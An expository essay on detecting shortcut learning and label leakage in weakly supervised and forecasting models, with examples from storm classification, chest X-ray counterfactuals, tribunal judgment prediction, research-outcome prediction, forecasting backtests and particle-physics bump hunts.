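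*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found a similar problem with blacking out part of an image, which pushes predictions towards unrelated categories and interferes with the model's use of the rest of the image. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so developers can leave patches out instead of blacking them out, and this substantially reduced the problem.

### Shuffling and impossible cases

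Shuffling a feature across cases keeps its values realistic, but it can produce impossible combinations with other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men. Shuffling storm features could similarly produce a storm with a reflectivity of 65 dBZ and no rain or hail.

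The model has to extrapolate to these cases, and its errors there can make a feature look more important than it is. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with artificial data in which they knew each feature's true effect and two of the ten features had a correlation of 0.9. When they shuffled the features one at a time, random forests and neural networks appeared to depend more on the correlated pair than on three other features with the same effect. Linear models did not have this problem, because they extrapolate in a straight line and the true relationship was linear. *TRIP* (2025) also reports inflated importance scores for correlated features and proposes a statistical test to detect when extrapolation is distorting them.

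One remedy is conditional shuffling, which gives each case a value that is plausible given its other inputs. In the storm example, developers could swap reflectivity values only between storms with similar rainfall, hail and wind. But this test is narrower, because it removes only the information that reflectivity adds to the other inputs.

Linear regression shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a feature has coefficient β and variance σ², and the other inputs explain a share R² of that variance. Hooker and Mentch's results imply the following increases in average squared error.

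| Method | Increase in error | With β = 1, σ² = 1 and R² = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across all cases | 2β²σ² | 2.00 |
| Shuffle conditionally | 2β²σ²(1 − R²) | 0.38 |
| Retrain without the feature | β²σ²(1 − R²) | 0.19 |

The coefficient is the same in every row, so the model's formula uses the feature equally throughout. If another input duplicated the feature exactly, conditional shuffling would have no effect, even on a model that used only the suspected column. Ordinary shuffling is therefore better at finding a dependence, provided that the developers check whether the shuffled cases are too odd for the model's answers to mean much. If both methods produce a large fall in performance, it is much safer to conclude that the model depends on the feature.

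### Stand-ins that survive the removal

Retraining can also understate a feature's importance when inputs are correlated. Take two features that each have coefficient 1 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them and none with the other inputs. Dropping either one and retraining raises the squared error by only 0.19, because the remaining feature supplies most of the same information. Dropping both raises it by 3.8, twenty times as much. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together and retraining. For the storm model, that means removing reflectivity along with rainfall rate and, probably, hail size.

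Developers can use the weak labels to check whether the removal worked. The retrained storm model agrees with the rule on only 71% of the labelled storms, so it has not recovered the rule from its remaining inputs. If it had still agreed on 97%, the developers should have suspected that the remaining inputs were standing in for the removed feature, no matter how accurate the model was against the surveys.

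Stand-ins may be impossible to list when the input is an image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted a patient's race from several types of medical image, although human experts could see no sign of it. Cropping or masking a visible feature can't be relied on to remove such information. *Mask of truth* (2024) masked different parts of medical images and found clear evidence of shortcuts in the accuracy scores for chest X-rays. It found none in the scores for glaucoma detection, but warns that shortcuts can be harder to see there.

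The retrained model may also learn a different shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites a finding that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on others. Developers therefore need to test the retrained model on ambiguous and conflict cases too.

### When the feature is also a real cause

Reflectivity helps predict damage, so even an ideal storm model might do worse without it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes this difficulty using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed, among cases that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among cases that have neither.

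A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is favourable. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its presence alone doesn't determine the label. A good model should ignore the name and use "not" together with the words around it.

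Joshi and colleagues separately removed two features from a language model's internal representation of a premise and hypothesis. One feature, a pair of exclamation marks, was irrelevant, and the other, the number of words the two sentences share, was useful. Removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy, but removing the information about shared words reduced it sharply. A developer who saw only the second result could easily mistake a necessary feature for a harmful shortcut.

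For a necessary feature, they recommend holding it fixed and changing the context, but the new context brings its own difficulties. They tested RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but in which the premise did not imply the hypothesis. It got 94% right on pairs from its usual dataset but only 56% on pairs from HANS, a test set designed to expose dependence on shared words. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so dependence on shared words does not explain the whole drop.

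Developers of the storm classifier could instead train a reference model on damage surveys, using the same inputs, and shuffle reflectivity for both models. If the reference model lost 6 points and the weakly supervised model lost 16, the weakly supervised model would depend on reflectivity more than the damage evidence warrants. This comparison requires enough independent labels to train a reasonable reference model, which many projects won't have.

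Removing a feature doesn't always improve a model, even when the feature is irrelevant to the target. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that, for the models it analyses, no condition on the true parameters alone guarantees a lower error after removal. The effect of removal also depends on how the useful features are distributed. A fall in accuracy after retraining without a feature therefore doesn't prove that the feature was legitimate.

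### Editing the feature in an image

Researchers can't shuffle a pacemaker between X-rays the way they can shuffle the values in a table column, so they have used image generators to make a *counterfactual*, a version of the same image with only the suspected feature changed.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME, an early method for removing a suspected feature from an image. FastDiME is a much faster version of an earlier system. It adds noise to an X-ray, then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards one without a pacemaker, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. An automatically generated mask confines the changes to a small area.

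To check that the method detects shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training data, they varied the share of patients with enlarged hearts who had a pacemaker.

| Patients with enlarged hearts who had pacemakers | AUROC, same mix as training | AUROC, balanced test | Average fall in predicted probability after removing a pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
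| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The edits had the largest effect on the classifier with the strongest shortcut. For the classifier trained on balanced data, the average effect was almost zero, but individual predictions still moved up or down by 0.12 on average, so some movement is normal. The results were broadly similar for chest drains in images of collapsed lungs, rulers beside skin lesions, and smiles in a classifier that predicted people's age.

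The main danger is that the generator also learned from biased images. If most patients with pacemakers have enlarged hearts, removing the pacemaker from an image may also shrink the heart, and a change in the classifier's prediction would then be a correct response to the smaller heart. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, but they still regard the problem as an important limitation.

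Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used an image generator to change the direction from which an X-ray appeared to have been taken, which can be a clue to how ill a patient is. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with an increasingly strong link between fluid and viewing direction in the training data. As the link strengthened, the share of predictions that changed after the edit rose from 11% to 47%. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a poor indicator of the shortcut. Counting changed predictions also requires no diagnoses for the test images.

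But some of those changes may have been justified. In the general tests of the generator, a separate classifier recovered the original fluid status from only 73% of images with an altered view. That classifier will have misread some of the other 27%, and in others the edit probably added or removed signs of fluid.

Expert review can reveal how often an edit adds a feature it wasn't meant to add. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added diseases to normal X-rays and asked two radiology readers to assess 800 of the edited images. The readers judged 93% realistic, although the study included no real images for comparison. They also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other diseases.

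Cooke and colleagues then found that adding one disease to an image raised existing models' predictions for all the other diseases they tested, and concluded that the models probably use shortcuts. The evidence is weak for predictions of an enlarged heart, because the edited images often did show one. It is more convincing for unrelated conditions that readers rarely saw in the edited images, such as a hernia.

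### Shuffling the evidence instead

Developers can also leave the suspected shortcut in place and scramble everything the model is supposed to use. For the storm model, they would keep each storm's reflectivity but swap its other measurements with another storm's. If accuracy hardly changed, the model would be ignoring those measurements.

Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, applies this idea to benchmarks with weak labels, where a system receives a question or claim along with some evidence. The audit uses two statistics. The Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS) concerns metadata such as the type of question or the form of the answer:

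MPDS = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system.

The metadata predictor simply gives the most common label for each type of case. The other statistic, ΔEvi, measures what happens when each question keeps its label but receives another question's evidence:

ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence.

A high MPDS suggests that a system could do well without reading the evidence, while a ΔEvi near zero means that the system tested did not benefit from having the right evidence.

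Shao's main example is an artificial version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Its ΔEvi was exactly zero, but its MPDS was 0.643, meaning that the metadata predictor fell well short of the full system. A developer who checked only MPDS might have been fairly reassured. Feng and colleagues' code words show one way this mismatch can arise, since a simple predictor can miss a pattern that depends on a combination of inputs. MPDS is also a crude measure. It equals 1 whether both accuracies are 50% or both are 80%, and it doesn't account for the accuracy a system could reach by always giving the most common answer.

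Shao built this example to show that the problem is possible, and found no existing benchmark with the same combination of a moderate MPDS and no dependence on evidence. A version reconstructed from real HotpotQA questions also had a ΔEvi near zero, but 578 of its 600 test cases had the same label. A model could score 96% by always giving that label, so using the evidence could improve its score only slightly.

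The result for SNLI depended on the model. Shao treated the premise as the evidence and first tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies, for which ΔEvi was −0.01. Four stronger language models gave values between 0.26 and 0.37, so the premise did matter to the labels, although the first result had suggested otherwise. The simple classifier had failed to use it. One of the stronger models still scored about 60% from the hypothesis alone, so it had a shortcut available even though it also used the evidence.

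On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with supporting or contradicting evidence, the simple classifier already had a ΔEvi of 0.13, and the stronger models reached 0.63 to 0.68. Those large values don't show that the models reasoned well. After shuffling, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, which is sensible when the evidence is unrelated. But a model can do this just by detecting that the claim and evidence don't match, and it could still badly misclassify claims paired with matching evidence.

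## Do forecasting models predict outcomes or recover how they were recorded?

Developers train a forecasting model on past cases whose outcomes they already know. They assemble these cases after the event, often from documents whose authors also knew what had happened. Suppose the weather service trained a model on archived descriptions of storms instead of radar measurements. Someone who knows that a storm tore the roof off a barn would probably have described its approach differently if it had passed harmlessly. The model could learn to recognise this difference, but a forecaster issuing a warning would have no description written after the storm to give it.

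Checking this model against damage surveys would not reveal the problem, because the telltale wording comes from the damage and so predicts the survey result as well as it predicts the weak label. The model would fail only on descriptions written before the damage. Developers of forecasting models therefore need both independent labels and inputs recorded before the outcome.

### Employment tribunal claims

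The UK Employment Tribunal settles disputes between workers and employers, such as those over unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. A forecast could help a worker decide whether to pursue a claim, but the forms the two sides submit before a hearing are rarely public. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses published judgments, which the tribunal writes after deciding the case. Its dataset covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments.

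For each claim, the classifier received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of about 80 tokens (words or parts of words). Language models had extracted both from the judgment and were instructed to leave the outcome out of the summary. The language model DeepSeek also read the judgments and labelled 32,030 training claims as a win, a loss or "other", which includes orders to submit more evidence. Watson and colleagues tested the classifier on the remaining 1,128 claims, for which a human expert had read the full judgment and recorded the outcome. The inputs, weak labels and independent labels all came from the same documents.

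The best classifier was a linear model that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Its macro-F1 was 62.27 out of 100, compared with about 51 for PhD students specialising in employment law who saw the same text.

Two annotators also marked any test claim whose text revealed the outcome. At least one annotator flagged 289 claims, or 26%. All but one of the classifiers did better on these leaky claims than on the other 839, which the study calls clean. The exception was a model that used single words, perhaps because it takes a phrase such as "judgment for claimant" to reveal a result. The clean claims may still contain hints, because the annotators were told to treat a claim as clean if it didn't explicitly state the outcome. Leaky claims could also be easier for other reasons, so the gap alone doesn't show that the classifiers used the leaks.

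To test this more directly, Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek which of the 5,000 phrases could plausibly reveal an outcome. It picked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". They then ran the three experiments described in the previous section.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, suspect phrases masked at test time | 60.85 |
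| Retrained without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |

A model that always answered "loss" would score about 22, so the suspect phrases carry a lot of information. Watson and colleagues conclude that the original model relied on these phrases and that the retrained model recovered genuine legal signals without them.

### Is a drop of 1.4 points meaningful?

The case for reliance rests partly on the fall from 62.27 to 60.85. If this were a fall in accuracy, it would mean 16 fewer correct answers on 1,128 claims. By the earlier formula for comparing two models on the same cases, that loss would be distinguishable from zero only if masking changed whether the answer was correct on fewer than about 67 claims, or 6%. If it did so on 10%, the 95% interval would run from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.3.

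The real uncertainty is probably larger. The dataset averages 2.5 claims per judgment, and claims from one judgment share facts. If a model's results on claims from the same judgment had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,128 claims would provide about as much information as 780 independent ones, and the limit would fall from 6% to about 4%. Macro-F1 also gives each category equal weight, although only about 12% of claims are in the "other" category. If F1 fell by 4.3 points in that category alone, that would account for the whole drop.

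The loss is even smaller after retraining, at 0.65 points, and the team retuned the model's settings for each retrained version. We can be fairly confident that removing the phrases did little harm, but the evidence that the original model depended on them is weaker.

Watson and colleagues also found that the suspect phrases were more likely than others to have very large weights in the linear model. This is better evidence that the model used them. But a large weight on a rare phrase affects few predictions, which could explain why masking all 200 made so little difference.

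### How good was the list of phrases?

A law professor and a law PhD candidate each reviewed 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek had marked 20 of the 30 as leaks. The reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak would have matched DeepSeek 67% of the time.

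The professor and DeepSeek agreed on 16 phrases. At most 10 of those can be phrases that DeepSeek had cleared, so the professor accepted between 6 and 16 of the 20 suspected leaks. One doubtful example is "unauthorised deduction from", which pushed predictions towards a win. Unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim that a worker would normally name before any hearing. The score of 56.07 may therefore partly reflect legitimate information about which kinds of claim tend to succeed.

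Leaks that DeepSeek missed are a bigger problem for the retraining result. The reviewers saw only 10 of the 4,800 phrases it had cleared. If a tenth of those phrases were leaks, DeepSeek would have missed 480, more than twice the number of phrases on the list of suspects. A random sample of 10 would still contain none of them about a third of the time.

Some of the missed phrases may overlap with masked ones. The words "the claimant failed to establish" contain three three-word phrases: "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". Removing only the middle one leaves two that reveal almost as much, and a retrained model could use either to recover its score. The score of 61.62 is therefore not evidence that the remaining signal is legal.

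Results like these suggest that the model could use other inputs, possibly including stand-ins. Comparing the retrained model's scores on leaky and clean claims could help reveal them. If the gap were as wide as before, the model would probably still be getting the outcome from the text.

Masking also can't undo a judge's choice of facts. A judge who has rejected a claim will tend to set out the facts that justify rejecting it, and a summary of the judgment will keep that selection even if its wording is neutral. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which models performed worse when they used documents from before the judgment. They point out that such documents may also lack relevant information, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

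### Predicting which research idea will work

Published papers are another record written by people who knew the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would perform better, given descriptions of both. The ideas might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

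They collected papers from AI conferences and used a language model to extract the methods each paper compared and their scores, mainly from the tables of results. They paired methods only within the same paper, because scores from different papers may not be comparable, and labelled each pair with the method that scored better on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The descriptions of the methods omitted all results, and at least one method in each test pair dated from after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended.

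GPT-4.1, with a tool for searching older papers, scored about 52% before fine-tuning and 77% after. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the order was reversed. A model that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, and one that kept its first guess would score 50%. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%).

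Human annotators checked the test labels against the papers and by the last round found errors in only 2.5%, so the labels closely match what the papers report. Nobody reran the experiments, so these are still weak labels for which idea works better. Researchers choose the benchmarks for their own papers and may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. They are also unlikely to publish a new method that loses.

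### Did the model learn which method the paper was promoting?

In many of the pairs, one idea is probably the paper's own method and the other an older baseline. A model that could identify which was which would score well without judging either idea's merits.

Wen and colleagues tested for several shortcuts:

- **Recency.** Accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won.
- **Length.** The model slightly favoured longer descriptions, but it could still identify complicated ideas that had lost.
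- **Famous laboratories.** Adding names such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to the losing idea's description did little harm.

The recency result is the best evidence against the promotion shortcut. A paper's own method is normally the newest one in it, so a model that always chose that method would do very well when the newer idea had won and badly when the older one had. The model's accuracy was similar in both groups, so it often failed to choose new methods that had won. The result doesn't rule out a weaker dependence on promotion. When the older idea won, both ideas were probably baselines, and the model could have judged those by their reputation in earlier papers while using signs of promotion for other pairs.

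The test with laboratory names is less informative. If the training descriptions didn't contain these names, the model could not have learned to use them.

The team also asked a language model to suggest traits that distinguished the ideas the system preferred from those it rejected. For each trait, they compared accuracy on pairs where the winner had more of it with accuracy on pairs where the winner had less. Across 289 traits, accuracy averaged 81.3% and 68.5%, respectively. Some of the largest gaps were for traits one would expect in a description of a paper's own method. For example, accuracy was 81.6% when the winner was more focused on novel conceptual frameworks and 61.2% when it was less so.

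But this search could have missed the most important shortcut, because Wen and colleagues discarded any trait that favoured the winner in more than 75% of pairs. A shortcut that explained all of the system's 77% accuracy would have to favour the winner in about 77% of pairs, so the filter would have removed it.

They also take as evidence against a trivial shortcut in the data that fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same data raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. But recognising a paper's own method may require up-to-date knowledge. GPT-4.1's training data would cover a baseline from 2023 but not a method from late 2024. GPT-3.5's training data end in 2021, so they would cover neither.

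The tests therefore don't rule out the promotion shortcut, and Wen and colleagues accept that the system may rely on spurious features. A direct test would record each idea's role in its paper and compare the system with a baseline that always chooses the paper's own method. Pairs where that method lost would be especially useful as conflict cases.

### Ideas that nobody had published

Unpublished experiments avoid the selection that favours successful methods. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from human experts or a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up the results whether or not the idea had worked. Reading a proposal was a poor guide to its success. On a ten-point scale, reviewers' average effectiveness rating for the language model's ideas fell from 6.0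 before the experiments to 4.1 afterwards, while their rating for the human ideas stayed at 4.8.

Wen and colleagues paired 35 of these ideas with their baselines and had 33 pairs left after removing ties. Their system got 21 right, or 63.6%. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% from the main test.

How to interpret the result also depends on how many of the new ideas beat their baselines, which neither paper reports in its main text. If 21 did, a model that always chose the new idea would also score 63.6%. If only 12 did, that model would score 36%, and the system's result would be much better evidence against the shortcut.

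In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took their pairs from public leaderboards instead. Two entries on a leaderboard often come from different papers, each promoting its own method, so a model is less likely to pick the winner by detecting which method a paper promotes. Under the same scoring rule as in the earlier study, fine-tuning raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 20% to 77%.

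Leaderboards have their own bias, because newer entries are often better. On the easiest pairs, most of the trained models did clearly better when the newer idea had won. One justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. On pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained Qwen models scored between 29% and 49%. The best of them scored 67.5% on the test set that Wen and colleagues had built, so some of what it learned transferred, but that might include a preference for newer methods.

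In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against newly run experiments rather than published results. Language models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and the team ran each one and measured its effect. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes. For 82% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt, without fine-tuning for the task. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the measured effects, although it underestimated the large ones.

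This is much better evidence that a model can predict experiments, because the labels don't depend on what anyone chose to publish. To balance the set, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. The proposals were meant to look plausible either way, but a predictor might still guess the intended effect from the wording. Many changes had the opposite effect, so accuracy on those would show how much the predictor depended on guessing the intended one.

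### Questions written after the answer

Forecasts of world events raise the same problem in the wording of the question. Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often use a *backtest*, which asks a model to forecast, as of a past date, an event whose outcome is now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can reveal its answers.

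The choice of questions can reveal their answers by logic alone. One dataset contained only questions settled by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A "no" could not be confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset consisted of questions settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of another was trivial for the same reason. The labelling mechanism leaves unsettled questions unlabelled, so the presence of a label reveals the answer. To prevent this, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

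Questions that language models write from news articles have a different fault, because newspapers seldom mention things that didn't happen. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero, but anyone who knew that the question came from a news article would answer yes.

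To measure the problem, Paleka and colleagues trained a shortcut-only model using DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, with only the questions and any answer options as input. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, about events that its training data could not have covered. The generated questions in the table come from a dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren. Metaculus and Manifold are forecasting platforms where people submit questions about the future.

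| Source of questions | Guessing | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from news, yes or no | 50% | Over 80% |
| Generated from news, four options | 25% | Up to 80% |
| Regenerated with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |

A model can legitimately score above the guessing rate by learning that some kinds of event are more common than others, which may explain the modest scores on Metaculus and Manifold. The much higher scores on generated questions are difficult to explain that way, but they don't prove that larger models used the same cues. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the benchmarks would lower published results.

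A model that searches the web can find leaks there too. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but a page may keep its original date after someone updates it. One page dated January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The order of search results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

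### How later evaluations responded

Several groups have since tried to remove these leaks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) still generated questions from news, but asked for a name or place instead of yes or no, which removes the bias towards yes. They also had a second language model rewrite any question that gave away its answer, and replaced web search with monthly snapshots of news articles.

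They then trained the model on questions with and without these repairs. The unrepaired questions made it worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned shortcuts, while the repaired ones made it better. This is more direct evidence of harm than the DeBERTa test, which shows only that the cues exist. The repaired questions may still give away some information about outcomes, because they come from reports of what happened. For example, one asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which implies that somebody will be. Parliament had already scheduled a vote in that case, but other questions may assume something that nobody knew at the time.

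A model may also reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. The usual check compares the model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, the date when those data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Training data are more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months, which produces the same drop in performance as leaked outcomes would.

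Even a partial memory can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie suppose that a leak moves the model's honest forecast h part of the way towards the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy.

Here w is 0 with no leak and 1 with perfect recall. The leak reduces the squared error from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)², so a leak with w = 0.5 removes three quarters of it. If the leak-free forecast h for an event that happened was 40%, this leak would raise it to 70% and cut the squared error from 0.36 to 0.09.

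Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores can't separate leaks from legitimate knowledge without outside information. This information could be a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests a leak. It could also be the scores of a second model known to have no leaks over the same period. If the first model's error rose by 0.05 between two periods and the second model's by 0.03, the leak would account for the remaining 0.02, provided that performance without leaks would have changed equally in both models. When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, they found one sign of a leak at a cutoff. Five other models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison showed no significant leak at the cutoffs tested, although the tests could have missed a small one.

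*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking the model's reasoning instead. Its method splits the explanation for a forecast into separate claims, dates each one, and makes the model try again if any claim depends on later knowledge. The method could miss a remembered outcome that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger safeguards for web search or frozen copies of the web. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a filter that removes search results containing later information. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. A forecaster may read many results for each question. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster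 around certain questions, which would lower that chance but make those questions much easier.

The most thorough solution is to save the evidence before the event. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) chose 150 open questions from two prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Starting on 14 September 2026, they searched four services every two days and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave models the stored results in order and scored the models' forecasts. They hid any result that showed the market's price, which a model could otherwise have copied.

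They also repeated the same searches with date filters after the questions had been settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results virtually stated the outcome. A backtest that relied on those filters would have measured a model's ability to find the outcome in the search results more than its ability to forecast it.

With the stored evidence, every model's forecasts were less accurate than the market's. Changing the search service altered a model's average squared error by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Tao and colleagues chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so the outcomes could not influence the choice. But this limited the test to questions that had to close within 14 days.

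## How do particle physicists test for this error?

Unlike forecasters, who often have to guess how hindsight shaped their labels, particle physicists who use weak supervision know exactly where their labels came from. They label each collision by checking whether one number falls within a range they chose.

That number is a mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons, and a heavy new particle created in a collision would decay almost instantly into lighter ones. The detectors might then record two *jets*, narrow sprays of particles. Physicists use the jets' momenta to calculate the dijet mass, the mass of a single particle that could have produced both jets. Nearly all pairs of jets come from familiar processes instead, and physicists call these events background.

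Background events become rarer as the dijet mass rises, so the mass spectrum (the number of events at each mass) falls smoothly. A new particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV would add a bump near that point. To look for such a bump, physicists choose a window of masses and fit a smooth curve to the events in the *sidebands* on either side. They then compare the number of events the curve predicts in the window with the number observed, and repeat this for other windows.

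If the window contains S signal events (from the new particle) and B background events, the significance of the excess is about S/√B standard deviations. Physicists usually require five for a discovery. In one simulated dataset, adding 1,000 signal events to a million background events gives a significance of 2.2 in the window. A classifier can help by selecting events whose jets look unusual. If it keeps a share ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background, it multiplies the significance by ε_S/√ε_B. Keeping 30% of the signal and 1% of the background would raise the significance from 2.2 to 6.6.

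### Labels from a mass window

Nobody can inspect a real collision and tell whether it produced a new particle, and classifiers trained on simulated collisions may learn the simulator's mistakes. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proposed training instead on two samples of real data with different proportions of signal and background. The classifier learns only to tell which sample an event came from.

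Let L be the ratio of how common an event's inputs are among signal events to how common they are among background events. Ranking events by L gives the best possible separation of signal from background. Suppose that a share f₁ of the first sample is signal, and a smaller share f₂ of the second. The best classifier for telling the samples apart ranks events by how much more common their inputs are in the first sample, which is

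[f₁L + (1 − f₁)] / [f₂L + (1 − f₂)].

The slope of this expression with respect to L is

(f₁ − f₂) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)²,

which is always positive. The expression therefore rises whenever L rises, and both classifiers put events in the same order. The physicists don't need to know f₁ or f₂ to train it. The proof does require background events to look alike in both samples, and signal events too, which is the independence condition described earlier.

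Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated jets, each started by a quark or a gluon. A network trained on 150,000 jets from two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%, performed about as well as a network trained on the true labels. But the researchers made the mixtures by shuffling pure samples together, which guaranteed that the condition held. In real data, quark jets from different kinds of collision can differ, and the researchers left that problem to later work.

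Measuring such a classifier's accuracy takes some outside information, though not a label for every event. If physicists know f₁ and f₂ for a small test sample, the shares of events that pass a cut-off are

share passing in sample 1 = f₁ε_S + (1 − f₁)ε_B

share passing in sample 2 = f₂ε_S + (1 − f₂)ε_B.

If the classifier keeps 68% of the jets in a mixture of 80% quark and 20% gluon jets, and 32% of the jets in a mixture of 20% quark and 80% gluon jets, it must be keeping 80% of quark jets and 20% of gluon jets.

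The 2017 paper warned that the method would not work for a class of events that might not exist in the data, such as those from an undiscovered particle. Physicists later adapted it to bump searches by using the window as one sample and the sidebands as the other. This version is called CWoLa hunting, from "classification without labels". If a new particle has a mass inside the window, the window contains more signal than the sidebands. If no such particle exists, there should be no difference between the two samples for the classifier to learn.

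Here, the weak label records whether the event's mass is in the window, and the target phenomenon is the production of a new particle. In the simulated dataset above, signal makes up about 0.6% of the events in the window, so more than 99% of the positive labels are wrong. The earlier formula for balanced error gives a perfect classifier a weak-label error of 49.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method can still work if the independence condition holds.

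### How the classifier learns the window

Physicists withhold the dijet mass from the classifier, but other inputs can reveal it. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) gives the example of a jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam. Jets in heavier pairs tend to have more of this momentum, so a classifier could use it to recognise which background events come from the window.

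A small difference of this kind is enough to cause trouble. Let b be the ratio of how common an event's inputs are among background events in the window to how common they are among background events in the sidebands. If the sidebands contain no signal, the best classifier for the weak labels ranks events by

b × [f₁L + (1 − f₁)].

Suppose that 1% of the window is signal. An event whose inputs are ten times as common in signal as in background (L = 10, b = 1) gets a value of 1.09. An event with no resemblance to signal (L = 0) gets 1.089 if its inputs are just 10% more common in the window's background (b = 1.1). *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of these methods, warns that such background differences will typically dominate training because signals are so rare.

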